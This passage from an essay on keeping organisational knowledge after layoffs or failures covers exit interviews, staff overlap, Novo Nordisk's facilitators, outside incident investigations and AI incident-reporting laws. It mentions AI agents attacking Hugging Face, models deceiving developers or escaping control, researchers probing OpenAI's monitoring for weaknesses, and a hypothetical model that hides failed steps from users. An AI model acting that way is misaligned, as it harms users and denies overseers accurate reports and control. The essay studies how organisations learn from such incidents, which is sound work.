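If the harm that leave would prevent is nine times the cost of leave, a 10 per cent chance of that harm is enough to justify it. Immediate dismissal would add little protection and would cost more if the suspicion were wrong, so it needs much stronger evidence. Frequent use of leave could still discourage reporting, so a company should limit it to people who pose a threat, as Mersey Care did.

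If the suspect is the chief executive, control of the records has to pass to someone who does not report to them, such as an independent director or an outside investigator. Anyone standing in for a sidelined manager also needs to know which tasks they have taken over.

### Five ways of keeping knowledge

An exit interview can recover facts, contacts and the reasons behind past decisions, but its value depends heavily on who asks the questions. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded by relying only on written sources or on a go-between who had never built one. A human resources officer interviewing a departing engineer is in much the same position as that go-between. The person taking over the work would be a better interviewer. Even then, experts leave out what seems obvious to them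 and, like the original makers of Fogbank, cannot mention what they never knew was important.

The reasons for rules take little effort to record, and written records survive a mass layoff. A useful entry gives the rule, the event that led to it and the evidence that would justify changing it. Staff should write it when they make the rule, because an employee facing dismissal has no time and little incentive to do so. The studies of retail stores and radio assembly give some support for writing things down, but a document conveys the reason for a threshold far better than it conveys the ability to spot an odd result.

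**Overlap between old and new staff** is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge, because the newcomer can do the work while an expert watches and corrects. The heart surgeons in Vilnius learned this way, though no comparison group shows how much it helped. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a structured way for junior doctors to hand over patients at the end of a shift. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent across nine hospitals, but this study had no comparison hospitals either, and a handover passes on facts about patients more than years of skill.

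The length of the overlap matters most for rare events. If one kind of strange result turns up every two months on average, a newcomer who overlaps with the expert for one month has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing it. With a six-month overlap, the chance is about 95 per cent. A company that can't wait that long could have the expert and the newcomer work through old cases together.

Overlap between outgoing and incoming staff also passes on bad habits, as Vaughan's work on NASA suggests. The company therefore has to choose carefully who trains the new staff, and should let an outsider ask why the team works the way it does. It should not ask anyone it removed for concealment to train their successor.

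**Retention pay** keeps all of a person's knowledge in the company, including their working relationships, but only while they stay. This gives the company time to use the other methods. The nuclear guidance suggests making arrangements to keep key people available during a change, but gives no evidence on whether bonuses work. An employee who stays only for the money may leave soon after receiving it, so some of the payment could depend on training a successor. None of it should depend on a launch date. Paying a manager who may have caused the failure will look like a reward.

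**Rehiring** former staff can bring back tacit knowledge that other methods failed to preserve, but only if they are willing to return. GM seems to have hoped for this with Cruise's former staff. A cheaper precaution is to agree with experts before they leave that the company can pay them for advice over the following year.

### Novo Nordisk's facilitators

Some organisations have responded to a crisis by creating a group to find out what people already know. Novo Nordisk, the Danish company known for its diabetes drugs, did this in the 1990s. Two fierce rivals had merged to form it in 1989. According to *Novo Nordisk (A)*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, headquarters and the American operations communicated poorly, and the company failed to adapt to changing rules at the Food and Drug Administration, the American medicines regulator. It had to withdraw the product it made for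 the American market and tell customers there to buy from its main competitor.

Rerup's *Attentional Triangulation* (2009) uses qualitative data collected over time to explain why the crisis came as a surprise. People at different levels of the company paid attention to different issues, and nobody put the weak signs of danger together. Rerup argues that organisations notice such signs when people keep watching an issue over time (stability), see it in detail (vividness), and connect what they see across levels and departments (coherence). A company could have many watchful people and still lack coherence, as OpenAI may have done before the Hugging Face break-in.

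Novo Nordisk wrote down a set of principles, the Novo Nordisk Way of Management, and created a group of facilitators to make sure its units followed them. *Integrated reporting at Novo Nordisk* (Dey and Burns, 2010) describes how this worked about a decade later. The facilitators relied mainly on interviews rather than performance figures. They reviewed 60 business units a year on a three-year cycle and typically made five recommendations to each. Senior executives received a single report that combined the recommendations.

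This let the executives learn about a unit without relying on its manager, and let the facilitators spot the same problem in several places. A standing group learns the company better than the outside observers whom Vaughan wanted to replace every year, but it is more likely to accept the company's habits.

An AI company could have facilitators ask each research group which alerts it had stopped reading and whom it would tell about a strange result. They would need to visit far more often than every three years, since models change within months. The evidence that this approach prevents accidents is weak. It comes from one successful company, Novo Nordisk, with no comparison group, and Dey and Burns studied how the company pursued its social and environmental goals, not how safely it made drugs.

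### Memory outside the company

Records held by outsiders survive even if a company closes the team involved. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious incidents in which AI agents acted against people's intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. They would then look for training that had rewarded the behaviour and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

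To do this they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For a deeper investigation, they could remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The outside investigation at OpenAI was much narrower than this. According to METR's statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. They studied how the models behaved over about a week in July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope. Their report can therefore preserve a lot about what the models did, but much less about why the May warning did not reach the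 people who needed it.

In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, which covered Uber's staffing and management as well as its software, shows how useful such a body could be.

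Forcing witnesses to answer might also make them more guarded if their answers could be used against them. American law keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, and a body that investigates AI failures would probably need similar protection.

California and New York have taken a smaller step by requiring large AI developers to report certain incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

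These deadlines give somebody outside the company a dated record before memories fade or staff leave. But a developer is unlikely to know the causes after 72 hours, so the first report may repeat an early explanation that turns out to be wrong. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, and a short, plain description. Investigators would need far more than that to reconstruct a decision.

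California's definition also leaves out most near misses. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore not qualify. The reports are confidential and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, so engineers at other companies may learn little.

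Voluntary reports can fill some of the gap. Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, the research group whose website the agents probed, each published an account of the October test, although no law required it. Neely argues that such reports can build a safety record before regulation arrives, but concedes that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open. Other companies may publish less if disclosure could do them more harm.

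At best, an outside record can preserve the sequence of events, the model's behaviour and the reasons people gave for their decisions, but not an engineer's sense that a result looks wrong, or the trust that makes a colleague ring that engineer before filling in a form. Outsiders can also add knowledge. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

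### A 40-person team after a missed warning

The figures in this example are invented. An AI company has a team of 40 that tests models for dangerous abilities. An evaluator notices that a new model sometimes hides failed steps from users, and tells her manager. The company releases it anyway, and the model damages several customers' data. The board considers closing the team, replacing its director and three managers, or merging it into four research groups without dismissing anyone.

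The company lists the team's 20 safety tasks. For each option, it counts the tasks that would no longer have an experienced owner, meaning somebody who has done the task before and would still have the time and authority to do it.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | No experienced owner after closure | After a change of leaders | After a merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running routine tests | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
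| Interpreting odd results | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Comparing models and passing on warnings | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Advising on releases and tracking the conditions attached to them | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 3 | 7 |

After a closure, the company's security team could take over only two routine tests. A change of leaders would leave the testing intact, but the new managers would not know which conditions their predecessors had attached to earlier releases. The merger would keep all 40 people but still leave seven gaps, because new managers would give some evaluators other work and nobody would be responsible for comparing results across the four groups.

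The board can reduce the number of gaps before it decides. If a central group of four evaluators kept the job of comparing models, a merger would leave four gaps instead of seven. Written records of past release conditions could close two of the three gaps left by a change of leaders.

Which option would prevent another missed warning depends on what happened after the evaluator spoke to her manager, not on the count. If the manager passed the warning on and the director suppressed it to protect the launch date, the board has a strong case for removing the director but no obvious reason to remove the three managers. If the manager didn't know who could stop a release, a new manager wouldn't know either, and the company needs a clear rule about whom to tell. Closing the team would remove everybody involved in the mistake, along with the evaluator who noticed the problem.

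Whichever option the board chooses, it should count the gaps again after six months. Suppose it replaces the leaders and writes down the release conditions, which leaves one gap. Six evaluators then resign, including the only two who could interpret one kind of odd result. The company now has two gaps, and its organisation chart would not show the new one if it still listed 40 people.
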